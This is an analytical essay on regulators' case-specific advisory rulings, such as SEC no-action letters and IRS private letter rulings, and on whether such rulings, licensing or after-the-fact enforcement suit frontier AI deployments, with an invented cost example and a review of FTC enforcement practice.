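# Case-specific advisory rulings as a way to govern frontier AI deployments

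## What a case-specific ruling is

A case-specific ruling is a regulator's written answer on how the law applies to one described set of facts. The requester, a person or firm unsure whether the law allows something it plans to do, describes the plan to the agency in charge and asks. The ruling applies only to the facts in the request, which are called the fact pattern. American agencies for tax, securities, antitrust, health care fraud and export control all issue such rulings. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, issued 777 in 2020 (Cauble, 2022, *Questions the IRS Will Not Answer*).

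Could a regulator govern new deployments of the most capable AI systems in the same way, by answering one described case at a time? The US government made decisions about individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but there is a longer record in tax and securities law, where officials have answered questions about what private parties plan to do for most of a century.

### How it differs from a regulator's other tools

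An agency that wants to define what firms may do can write a general rule, which binds everyone in a class from then on. It can also publish a guideline, which is just as general but only explains how the agency reads the law. Tax authorities call this a public ruling, and the IMF (2004), in *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?*, distinguishes it from a private ruling, which a single taxpayer requests about its own future transactions. The agency can instead wait until a firm has acted and then bring an enforcement case, or it can require firms to get a licence before they act.

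Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, classifies regulatory tools by whether the agency settles its policy before or after the firm acts, and by whether that policy is broad or tailored to one firm. A rule is broad and settled beforehand. An enforcement case is tailored to one firm and decided after it acts. A licence is also tailored to one firm, but the agency decides beforehand. An advance ruling is any case-specific ruling that a firm may, but need not, obtain before it acts. It is as narrow as a licence, but the firm chooses whether the agency decides beforehand. A firm that doesn't ask for a ruling acts at its own risk and may face an enforcement case later. Because firms need not ask, advance rulings supplement ordinary enforcement and cannot replace it.

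American tax authorities use all four of Givati's tools. They write detailed rules on which investors must report the income of foreign corporations. They challenge transactions that lack economic substance case by case, after the fact, and avoid giving guidance on them. A corporation that wants to distribute a subsidiary to its shareholders tax-free can ask for a ruling first. Most charities must apply for recognition before they are exempt from tax, which amounts to a licence.

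In practice, an optional ruling can work almost like a compulsory licence once the firms around the requester insist on it. Lockhart, in *SEC No-Action Letters*, studied letters written around 1970 by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, about resales of unregistered shares. No law required a seller to have such a letter, but many brokers refused to sell without one unless the customer brought an opinion from a lawyer they considered reliable. The brokers feared disciplinary proceedings. The SEC had warned them that a private lawyer's opinion might not protect them, and investigators were likely to ask why a large, questionable sale had no letter.

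### Five American instruments

The SEC's no-action letter is the model for many of the others. A person or firm unsure whether a product, service or action would violate federal securities law writes to the SEC's staff. If the staff grants the request, it replies that it would not recommend enforcement action to the Commission on the facts described, according to *No Action Letters*, an SEC guide for investors. Formally, the reply covers only what the staff will do and leaves open whether the plan is lawful. To explain what a statute or rule means in an actual situation, the staff writes an interpretive letter instead. The SEC set out this distinction in *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980).

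An IRS private letter ruling interprets the law and applies it to the taxpayer's facts. The agency's stated purpose is to promote voluntary compliance and consistent administration of the tax laws, according to *Forms of Advice* (2011), part of the IRS staff manual.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who polices fraud in federal health programmes, gives advisory opinions under a 1996 statute. For example, a hospital can describe an existing or proposed arrangement with a group of doctors and ask whether it would break the law against paying for patient referrals. The inspector general publishes the opinion without the requester's name.

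The equivalent in antitrust law is the Justice Department's business review letter. Firms that plan a joint venture or want to share information with competitors can ask the department's Antitrust Division whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency within the Commerce Department, issues advisory opinions on how its regulations apply to a transaction described to it, including whether the exporter needs a licence. It also sends is-informed letters, in which it tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters are not case-specific rulings in the sense used here, because the agency starts the process and the company has not described a plan.

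These instruments bind their agencies to very different degrees, from a staff view that the agency may reconsider to an opinion backed by statute.

### How the SEC and the IRS began to give rulings

Both practices developed around new laws whose meaning was unclear. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933 and created the SEC the year after. *The Freedom of Information Act and the Agencies* (Smith, 1970), a speech by a sitting SEC commissioner, traced the no-action letter to the agency's early years, when people who seemed willing to comply needed guidance on concepts that were new and rather broadly stated.

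By the time Smith spoke, some 80 or 90 percent of requests came from people who had acquired shares privately and wanted to resell them without registering the sale. Under the law, the answer depended on whether they had originally bought the shares "with a view to" distributing them, so the staff had to infer their original intent from later misfortunes such as a divorce, a lost job or a child in hospital. Lockhart reports that a single SEC division was issuing about 5,000 no-action letters a year in 1968. The agency adopted Rule 144 in 1972 to replace the inquiry into intent with objective standards, and in 1980 the same division reported issuing more than a thousand letters a year.

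The tax practice is older. When the federal income tax began in 1913, the Bureau of Internal Revenue, the forerunner of the IRS, set up a correspondence unit to handle the many questions it received, according to an IRS timeline (2019). At first it tried to answer them all, even hypothetical ones. *Tax Questions, User Fees, and Private Letter Rulings* (Gooch, 2020) recounts that in 1919, as more Americans came under the tax, the bureau announced that it could not answer "every question which the invention or ingenuity of the inquirer may devise" and limited itself to transactions that had already taken place. The bureau's *Income Tax Rulings* (1919) collected 655 of its answers from that year, with a warning on the front that they lacked the force of Treasury decisions.

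An answer about a completed transaction helps with the tax return but comes too late to change the deal. Rulings on planned transactions seem to have become a regular programme around 1940. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) cites a 1990 history whose title places the programme "at the Half Century Mark". An early IRS procedure, written under the 1939 tax code, also gave the national office jurisdiction over prospective transactions.

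### The life of a ruling

A ruling starts with a written request. On the instructions page *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters*, SEC staff encourage requesters to research the law first and submit what they find. The IRS asks for the relevant facts, the questions, the legal authority and an explanation of how that authority applies to the facts. It also charges a fee, which Gooch put in 2020 at $6,000 to $30,000, or $2,800 for most taxpayers with gross income under $250,000.

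A ruling depends heavily on the requester's statement of facts, because the staff work mainly from it. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* describes the routine at agencies such as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator: an enforcement official evaluates the facts as given and, if they pass, drafts the letter. Agencies know this is a weakness, so they refuse some questions. In 1980, for example, the SEC's corporate finance division listed the matters it would not address. The list included hypothetical questions, since readers might misapply the answers to real situations, and several questions whose facts the staff could not verify.

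The IRS keeps a similar list, which in 2021 named 141 topics on which it would not rule and 63 on which it ordinarily would not. For many of these topics, the answer depends heavily on the facts of each case. Cauble objects that these are the questions the IRS should rule on, because a ruling could settle them and general guidance cannot. An AI regulator that declined to rule on such fact-dependent questions would have few left to rule on.

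Staff then ask questions. Givati writes that within 21 days of receiving a request, an IRS official meets the taxpayer and indicates, where possible, what the recommendation will be. Taxpayers who expect a refusal commonly withdraw the request, though the IRS then alerts the officials who may later examine their tax returns. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers withdrew about 320 of some 1,650 requests a year. The published rulings therefore overstate how readily the IRS agrees to requests.

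The decision may be very short. Until 1980, replies from the SEC's corporate finance division restated the facts and commonly ran to four pages or more. Because it was short of lawyers, the division then began attaching its position to the incoming letter, so the requester's own description became the record of what the staff had considered. The decision can also go against the requester. Of the 351 SEC replies from early 1969 that Lockhart examined, about 40 percent were unfavourable.

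An agency can also attach conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this in its first no-action letter, issued in 2017 to Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart's model for approving and pricing loans used education and employment history alongside credit score and income, and the company was unsure whether it had done enough to comply with the law against discrimination in lending. *New From the CFPB*, a bulletin from the law firm Manatt, reports that the letter covered only the model described in Upstart's application and lasted three years, after which it could be renewed. Upstart agreed to report on the loan applications it received, how it decided them and how it would limit risks to consumers. The bureau kept its power to supervise the company and take enforcement action. The fixed term and reporting made the arrangement resemble a regulatory sandbox, in which a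 firm tests a product under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed or clarified rules. Because the letter concerned a predictive model, it is closer to the AI case than a ruling on a share sale or a corporate spin-off.

The older practices were slow to publish their rulings. Until the SEC opened its letters to the public in October 1970, specialist lawyers shared copies with each other and no one else had access. The agency's rule, the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, now covers the requests as well as the replies. The IRS resisted publication for longer. By the time Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1976, at least two federal appeals courts had held that the agency must release its rulings, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Grenier v. US Internal Revenue Service*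 (1978). A later court read the act as requiring disclosure while protecting taxpayers' privacy, and the IRS came to accept that reading. It now publishes its letter rulings in anonymised form.

The requester acts on the ruling, expecting the agency to honour it. Lawyers call this reliance. The IRS will generally not revoke a letter ruling retroactively if the law has not changed and the taxpayer disclosed the facts completely and accurately, acted in good faith and carried out the plan as described. Other taxpayers may read the published version for some indication of the agency's thinking, but they have no right to rely on it.

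Some rulings end on a fixed date, as Upstart's did. Others last until the agency withdraws them, which can take decades. In November 2022, for example, SEC staff withdrew letters on advertising issued in 1987 and 1988, according to the Division of Investment Management's list of modified and withdrawn statements.

### Models and deployments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A model can lose this label without changing if better ones appear. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer has produced by training, and it does nothing until someone runs it.

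A deployment is the model in use. To describe one, a developer has to state at least which version of the model is running, what safeguards are in place, who can use it and what they may use it for. Safeguards might include filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts.

Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. Its developer could offer it to the public behind filters that block requests for working attacks. It could also offer the same weights, without those filters, to a few dozen vetted security researchers who test systems with the owners' permission. The risks differ because the public service has to withstand anonymous users who try to get around the filters, while the restricted one depends on how well the developer vets the researchers and protects their accounts. A regulator who ruled on the model alone would have to guess at these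 conditions, and would probably either forbid the restricted service because of the public one or allow the public service because of the restricted one.

The deployment is therefore the better fact pattern for a ruling, but it can change quickly. A developer can swap the model version, loosen a filter or admit new customers, and each change alters the facts on which the regulator based its answer. If the developer publishes the weights, it gives up control over both safeguards and users, which leaves little to describe except the model.

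### Four tests

Experience with the older rulings suggests four tests for an AI version: predictability, capture, precedent drift and speed. All but precedent drift came up in the first testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1975), the record of a hearing on whether the IRS should make its rulings public.

Predictability is how well firms can tell in advance what the law allows. Martin Ginsburg, who chaired the tax section of the New York State Bar Association, testified that rulings gave taxpayers some certainty in a very complex tax world. At least the taxpayers who had rulings gained that certainty. Senator Floyd Haskell, who chaired the hearing, worried about a body of "secret law" that only regular visitors to the IRS knew, and Ginsburg agreed that the problem was real.

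Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Haskell asked whether private dealings created a danger of undue influence by people in constant contact with the agency. Ginsburg thought not, and joked about never having managed to exert much influence of any kind. But Ginsburg spoke for some 1,800 tax practitioners whose clients requested the rulings, so the denial is weak evidence.

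Precedent drift is a gradual widening of what a regulator allows, or a shift in the accepted meaning of the law, through a series of individual rulings. *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary* (2016) traces an example at the SEC, where an open-ended standard about a company's ordinary business operations became something like a set of rules. Almost all the precedent came from nonbinding staff letters that gave minimal reasons. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had seen a related problem in 1970, when it urged the SEC to publish the policies behind its no-action letters as rules, as far as feasible.

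Speed is how long an answer takes compared with how long the requester can wait. Ginsburg told the subcommittee that nobody would seek a ruling without some assurance that it would arrive before the deal had to close. According to Givati, the IRS rarely issued a ruling in under 90 days. Many took between 90 and 183 days, and a request with complex facts or a novel issue could take six months to a year. A request about a new frontier deployment would usually involve both complex facts and a novel issue.

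## When ruling case by case beats a general rule

Answering firms one at a time takes much more work per firm than publishing a rule, so a regulator needs a good reason to do it. Givati's reason is that agencies lack information about individual firms. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is considering a ban on a polluting production technology. Some firms would respond by switching to a cleaner process, which is what the agency wants. Others would build their plants abroad and take the jobs with them. The EPA would like to apply the ban only to firms that would switch, but it can't tell which ones those are because only the firms know their own circumstances.

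If nearly all firms would react the same way, not knowing how a particular firm will react does little harm. The agency can write a general rule banning or permitting the technology and accept that a few firms will get the wrong treatment. Ruling on firms individually becomes worthwhile when their likely reactions are mixed.

### Why waiting until firms act can go wrong

An agency can tailor its policy without an approval procedure by waiting until firms have acted and then judging each one on its facts. Firms can often predict that judgment and take it into account before they act. But by the time the agency decides, the firm has already spent its money, which changes what the agency wants to do.

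The agency may become too strict once a plant is built. The owner can't move a finished plant abroad, so the EPA can declare its technology illegal and count on the owner to pay for a refit. Firms foresee this and build elsewhere from the start, so the agency loses a plant it would have been glad to permit. Givati uses the term "hold-up problem" for a regulator's temptation to be strict after a firm has made an investment it can't easily undo. Tax authorities face the same problem with gas exploration. They may want to promise low taxes to encourage drilling, but once a company finds gas, the public may forget how unlikely the discovery was and demand a larger share.

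The agency may also become too lenient once undoing a firm's action would be very costly, which is called the leniency problem. If city officials find that a finished apartment building breaks the city's standards, enforcing those standards would impose ruinous costs on the residents. Builders know this, so they put up the building. Merging companies can count on similar leniency, because restoring competition after a merger is expensive and may be impossible.

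Hold-up hurts firms and leniency helps them, so the firms that ask for an advance ruling are those that fear hold-up and want the agency to commit itself before they invest. A firm that expects leniency does better not to ask, since a request would let the agency refuse while refusing is still easy. Optional rulings therefore solve the problem of hold-up but not leniency. Licensing solves both because every firm must apply first, but it needlessly delays firms that ordinary enforcement would have handled well.

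In *An Incomplete Contracting Approach to Administrative Law*, Givati (2016) derives these results from a formal model in which the agency's best choice depends on how much firms differ and on the social cost of approval procedures. The 2014 article orders the four tools by how often a ban would do good. If a ban would do good in almost every case, the agency should impose one. If it would do good in most cases, licensing is better, because firms that expect a refusal won't apply and the agency has only the exceptions to process. If a ban would do harm in most cases, the agency should let firms act without approval, offer rulings to those that want them and rely on enforcement for the rest. If a ban would do harm in almost every case, a general permission is enough.

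Givati concluded that agencies used both advance rulings and licensing too little. In 2014 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, had no procedure for approving an employer's hiring methods in advance. The EPA did give assurances that it would not act, but only "in extremely unusual cases".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, not Givati's. A regulator faces ten planned AI deployments. Six are public services, each worth −2 to society if the regulator permits it without conditions and +1 if the regulator requires a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for working cyberattacks. The other four are restricted services for vetted security researchers, each worth +3 if permitted without conditions. The filter would block the researchers' work, so requiring it amounts to refusing the service, which is worth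 −1 because software flaws go unfound.

The regulator doesn't know a plan's type until it examines the plan. Each ruling or licence takes the regulator's time and delays the developer, and c denotes the combined burden.

| Regulator's approach | Six public services | Four restricted services | Cost of rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × (−1) = −4 | none | 2 |
| General permission | 6 × (−2) = −12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | none | 0 |
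| Enforcement only after the fact | 6 × (−2) = −12 | 4 × (−1) = −4 | none | −16 |
| Voluntary rulings plus enforcement | 6 × (−2) = −12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4c | −4c |
| Licensing | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 10c | 18 − 10c |

The strict rule requires the filter everywhere. The public services become safe enough to be worth having, but the restricted ones disappear, and the total is 2. A general permission keeps the restricted services but lets the public ones run without a filter, so the gains and losses cancel out.

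Enforcement after the fact does much worse than either, even though the regulator knows the facts of every deployment by then. The developers of the six public services launch without a filter because they expect the regulator to be reluctant to disrupt a service that many people already use. The developers of the four restricted services never launch because they expect the regulator to order them to install the filter after they have spent their money. The total of −16 assumes the worst case for both problems.

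If the regulator now offers voluntary rulings, the four developers who feared hold-up ask for one, receive permission and launch. This improves the total by 16 − 4c. The other six don't ask, and nothing changes for them. A general permission would have had the same result without the 4c that the regulator and the developers spend on rulings.

Licensing gets every deployment right but requires ten decisions. If c is the cost of each decision, licensing beats voluntary rulings when c is below 3 and the strict rule when c is below 1.6. Above 1.6, the regulator should require the filter everywhere and accept losing four good services.

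Voluntary rulings can't be the best option in this example, because leniency protects every harmful deployment. Givati allows for firms against which later enforcement works well. If the regulator could order the filter for five of the six public services after launch without much disruption, their developers would expect the order and install the filter from the start. Voluntary rulings would then yield 5 − 2 + 12 − 4c, or 15 − 4c. They would beat licensing if c was above 0.5 and the strict rule if c was below 3.25. A voluntary system therefore depends on the regulator's power over developers who never ask for a ruling.

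### How often the same question comes up

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, whereas officials settle the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, afterwards. A rule usually costs more to create because someone has to work out the answer in advance. A standard usually costs more to use because people have to guess what it requires and an official has to work out the answer again in every case. A rule only has to be written once, so the more often a command applies, the better a rule looks. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

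An advance ruling gives one firm the certainty of a rule, but the agency has to repeat much of the work for the next firm. If writing a rule takes as much work as fifty rulings, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than fifty similar requests. The SEC had evidently reached that point with resales of privately acquired shares when it adopted Rule 144.

Rulings can save some of this work if other firms may rely on them too, because, as Givati points out, a firm in the same circumstances then doesn't need to ask for its own. But the agency has to describe those circumstances well enough for other firms to recognise them. If it can't, firms in quite different positions may claim the same treatment, and the ruling becomes a crude general rule. Givati thinks this could easily happen, because if the circumstances had been easy to put into words, the agency could have written them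 into a rule instead.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail, and a rule settled in advance can still make distinctions. Once the regulator has learned that vetting separates the good unfiltered services from the bad ones, it can write a rule that requires filters for services open to the public but not for those limited to vetted researchers. For the ten deployments, such a rule would yield 18 minus the cost of drafting it, and no developer would need a ruling. Case-by-case rulings are therefore most valuable while the regulator is still finding out which distinctions matter.

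### How well the theory fits frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues counted only a handful of frontier AI developers in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, in which developers say how they will test and control their most capable models. By Kaplow's reasoning, an industry this small hardly justifies the expense of detailed rules.

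The regulator would rule on deployments, though, so the number of developers is a poor guide to its caseload. One company may run several models, each in several services, and change them often. A dozen companies could easily produce hundreds of requests a year.

Ruling case by case is also harder when the industry is small. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that observes what firms do, infers their costs and then sets its requirement. Firms that are large relative to the market will act strategically to influence that requirement, which they couldn't do if the regulator had fixed the rule in advance. For example, a leading AI developer might install a weak safeguard so that a strong one looks too expensive to require of anyone. Advance rulings don't remove this danger if the regulator judges what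 safeguards are reasonable by current industry practice.

The small number of firms also weakens a restraint on the regulator. If each decision sets a precedent, an agency that forgives one firm has to consider all the firms that have yet to act, and Givati expects less hold-up and leniency when there are many of them. Frontier AI has few. The same developers do return with new models, which gives the regulator some reason to protect its reputation, but Givati doubts that reputation is enough. Officials often stay in a post only briefly, their superiors judge them on short-term results, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a harsh decision was hold-up or a soft one was undue leniency.

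The variety of deployments is a better argument for individual decisions. General rules for frontier AI have to sort models by some measurable feature, and the obvious candidates are poor. Early regulations used the amount of computing power spent on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, and recommends that any legal threshold be open to change. Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not distinguish a public service from a restricted one running the same weights.

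How hard a release is to undo depends on its form. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator cannot recall the copies, so the leniency problem is at its worst. A developer planning such a release would gain little from asking for a ruling first. The developer of a large public service could switch it off quickly, but businesses may have built products on it, and the regulator would have to weigh their losses, as city officials weigh those of the apartment owners. A restricted service with a few dozen customers is the easiest to stop, so its developer has the most to fear from the regulator changing its mind and the best reason to ask first. A voluntary system would therefore tend to attract requests about deployments that are easy to correct later and miss many of the ones that are hard to reverse.

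Fines might change this. In Givati's model, the agency decides after the fact whether to permit or prohibit an act. A regulator that could also impose heavy fines could punish a developer for releasing dangerous weights without having to undo the release, and the threat might persuade developers to ask beforehand. But the threat works only if developers believe it, and a government may hesitate to impose a fine that would cripple one of the few leading firms.

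In Givati's theory, the firm has the information the regulator lacks and passes it on by requesting a ruling. The worst mismatch with frontier AI is that the developer of a new model may not know how dangerous the deployment is either. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that a rigorous science of testing models for dangerous capabilities was far off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found unsettled questions across the whole process of managing these risks.

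*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion for failures. It also found that current AI standards deal almost entirely with a developer's procedures and rarely with what a system must demonstrably do. Even if a developer discloses everything it knows, the regulator may still be unable to say whether the deployment is safe enough.

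Suppose the regulator in the invented example licenses all ten deployments but misjudges some. Compared with the right decision, letting a public service run without its filter lowers the total by 3, and refusing a restricted service lowers it by 4. If the regulator misjudges a quarter of each type, the total drops from 18 − 10c to 9.5 − 10c. If each decision costs 1, licensing beats the strict rule only while the regulator is wrong less than about 18 percent of the time. A regulator that tossed a coin would do worse than the strict rule even if its decisions cost nothing. These averages leave out the chance of a single disastrous mistake, which could outweigh all the rest.

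An older argument for individual decisions doesn't depend on firms knowing the answer. Givati quotes Warren Baker, who argued in 1957 that an agency may know too little about a problem to write a rule and may have to decide case by case until it has enough experience. This is the strongest argument for individual decisions on frontier AI, provided that the regulator learns from each one.

 

To learn this way, a regulator needs reports on what happened after launch and an end date on each ruling so that it can correct a mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau included both in its letter to Upstart.

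### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues asked in 2024 how specific the law on frontier AI should be. A legislature could require developers to follow a principle, for example that their systems be "safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as a fixed protocol for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Specific rules are easier to enforce than principles and give developers more certainty about what the law requires, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking.

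They recommended starting mainly with principles, with regulators and outside auditors closely watching how developers complied and governments urgently building up expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time. How specific requirements should be depended on the practice. Rules for reporting ordinary software flaws could already be fairly specific, because companies had long experience rewarding outsiders for finding them. Requirements to prevent misuse should stay abstract, since the best techniques were likely to change.

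Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on seven assumptions. Five are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. The other two are the most relevant to rulings.

One argument is that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than it can write detailed rules, which is close to an argument for case-specific decisions. A developer learns very little from a principle such as "reduce risk to an acceptable level" until someone applies it to an actual deployment. If the regulator waits until after launch to apply it, it runs into hold-up and leniency.

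Frontier developers may also be able to cope with legal uncertainty, because they are few and rich. If so, they have less need of the certainty that a ruling offers, and a voluntary system loses some of its appeal. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers might instead have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one would at least let the regulator object before deployment, when objecting is easier. If the developer also had to wait for approval, as some bills would require, this would be a licensing system. The chapter takes no position on which means of enforcement is best.

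Schuett and colleagues also say that rules would be preferable if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could describe them, if others could improve those measures as well as the developers could, and if legal certainty were a main goal. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order from their proposal, starting with concrete rules by in-house experts and later adopting a more principle-based approach.

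Since then the law has become somewhat more specific. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) records that the Code details how developers can comply with two articles of the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the companies' own safety policies informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Schuett and colleagues had roughly this path in mind, from company practice to written law.

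Technical standards have lagged behind the law. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases, contrasts frontier AI with car making, which has an established safety standard, and with offshore energy, where regulations have required safety cases since 1992. Frontier AI still lacked relevant standards of its own. A regulator reading a developer's safety case in 2026 had more law to apply than in 2024, but few agreed ways to judge whether its argument succeeded.

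### The FTC's preference for enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, chose to enforce case by case rather than set rules in advance. Early in 2026 Chris Mufarrige, director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking personally at a privacy conference in Washington, said the current FTC would not issue "ex ante regulations to set rules of the road for everybody", according to Duball (2026), in *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement*.

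Meador's reasons resemble the argument from experience. Agency officials keep having to work out how the law applies to market situations that none of them had thought of a year earlier. Whether AI-generated content deceives people depends on what a reasonable user expects and what the company promised, which Meador called "very fact-specific". Other companies are supposed to take notice of each enforcement action and adjust.

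This works reasonably well for the AI cases that the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) described to the Senate in April, which mostly concern false advertising. For instance, the FTC alleged that Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as nearly 99 percent accurate when it did no better than a coin flip. The resulting order forbids such claims unless the company has evidence for them. A company can stop making a false claim at once, and few customers suffer if it does, so neither hold-up nor leniency is much of a problem.

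Later enforcement doesn't always repair the damage. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which had allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its product, but suspended part of the judgment because the defendants couldn't pay. The harm from a frontier model could be far larger and much harder to measure in money.

Enforcement also leaves companies exposed to changes in the agency's view of the law. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate large numbers of customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the service gave others the means to deceive consumers and was unfair in itself. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside and concluded that neither claim had a basis in law. A later commission could reverse course again, and a company that had read the 2025 decision as permission would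 have no commitment from the FTC to rely on.

The FTC sometimes offers reassurance in advance. It said in a policy statement that it would not enforce certain parts of the children's privacy law against organisations that check users' ages without first getting parental consent. Companies might otherwise have feared that the check itself would break the law. In Givati's terms, this general permission solves a hold-up problem without any company having to ask for a ruling.

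The FTC told the Senate that on AI it was targeting bad actors "rather than burdening innovation by regulation". A developer that believes this has little reason to fear hold-up, and so little reason to request a ruling even where an agency offers one. This may partly explain why some ruling programmes receive so few requests.

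## Who asks for a ruling and what they must disclose

Firms ask for rulings far less often than the amount of unsettled law would suggest. The longest record is for tax, where Givati counted 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981, 3,920 in 1989 and 1,436 in 2007. Cauble reported 777 for 2020. Belnap, Hoopes and Hadfield (2025), in *Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk?*, put the figure for 2023 at more than 2,000, though some of that increase may come from differences in what each count includes. Givati thinks an older count of 51,075 for 1997 is a mistake, perhaps because it included routine requests to change an accounting method.

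The Justice Department's opinions on foreign bribery are much rarer. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, and a company can ask the department whether a planned payment or deal would lead to enforcement. According to the Department of Justice's *Summaries for Opinion and Review Procedure Releases* (2024), it never published more than four answers in any year from 1980 to 2014. It then published none until August 2020, when it cleared a company's fees to an affiliate of a foreign investment bank with government links. That brought the total to 62 in forty years, according to K&L Gates' *DOJ Releases Its First FCPA Advisory Opinion Since 2014* (2020). The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Long-Awaited FCPA Advisory Opinion* (2020) noted that a senior official, Matthew Miner, had urged companies to ask about mergers and acquisitions more than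 two years earlier, but the department issued no opinion until that one.

The health inspector general and the Antitrust Division also run small programmes. In recent years the inspector general has issued at most a few dozen opinions a year, and the Antitrust Division a handful of business review letters. Australia's tax office, by contrast, issues thousands of private rulings. It charges no fee, and many of the questions come from ordinary people who want to know, for example, how the sale of an inherited house is taxed.

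One reason for the gap is that more people have tax questions than plan joint ventures with competitors. Another is that some requesters have more to lose. An Australian who gets an unwelcome answer owes some tax, but a company that asks about a suspicious payment abroad has told prosecutors about it. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that the request can amount to self-disclosure if the department dislikes what it reads. The company can't present its question as a hypothetical either, because the department answers only about "specified, prospective – not hypothetical – conduct", as JD Supra's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Advisory Opinion* explains.

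The counts also depend on which questions an agency will answer. The IRS restricted rulings on corporate reorganisations and spin-offs for years before reopening them in 2024, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS renews corporate tax opportunities with letter rulings*. In March 2026 the New York State Bar Association reported that taxpayers were still reluctant to ask, partly because IRS policy had gone back and forth. Bloomberg Tax's *Bar Group Urges IRS to Resume 'Significant Issue' Letter Rulings* (2026) says the association wanted the IRS to resume ruling on a single doubtful point without examining the whole deal. By May the IRS had agreed to do so in limited circumstances, the National Law Review reported. An AI regulator that kept changing which questions it would answer could expect the same reluctance.

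### Why taxpayers stay away

Givati's 2009 article opens with the puzzle that tax scholars called advance rulings indispensable, yet the IRS issued only 1,436 letter rulings in 2007. That year, taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS. The comparison is rough, since many of those disputes must have come from ordinary returns for which nobody would have considered buying a ruling. Still, the number of rulings is small for a country with so much tax law.

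Cost only partly explains why taxpayers don't request more rulings. Rulings were free until 1987 and the fee stayed below $600 until 1990, yet taxpayers did not flood the IRS with requests in those years. The IRS's *1545-1522 Supporting Statement* estimates that each request for a ruling or similar letter takes an average of 80 hours. But a company planning a large deal usually pays for tax advice anyway, and its lawyers can reuse much of that research in the request.

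Givati therefore looks at the taxpayer's strategy. Suppose the law on a deal has two plausible readings, and one means less tax. The taxpayer can ask for a ruling first, or can do the deal, file a return using the low-tax reading and wait. At the time of the article the IRS audited about 1 percent of returns, so asking raised the chance of official attention from about 1 percent to 100 percent. Audits have since become rarer, which increases the incentive to keep quiet. By late 2025 the IRS had examined 0.36 percent of individual returns and 0.57 percent of corporate returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023.

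The largest companies can't assume they will avoid an audit. In 2004 the IRS audited all of the largest companies in some industries, and for 2022 it had opened or finished examinations of 29 percent of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets. But an auditor reading a huge return may miss the one doubtful item that a ruling request would identify.

Requesting a ruling also puts the taxpayer before a better-informed judge, which is a disadvantage. Specialists in the national office write rulings, while less expert local staff carry out audits. Auditors' mistakes help the taxpayer on balance, because the taxpayer can appeal if an auditor wrongly rejects the low-tax reading and say nothing if the auditor wrongly accepts it.

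The IRS also has reason to be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because it publishes its rulings, while other taxpayers don't find out when an auditor lets a return pass. The statute forbids anyone to cite these rulings as precedent, but lawyers and some courts use them to show how the agency reads the law. Approving one taxpayer's request therefore makes it harder for the IRS to refuse the next.

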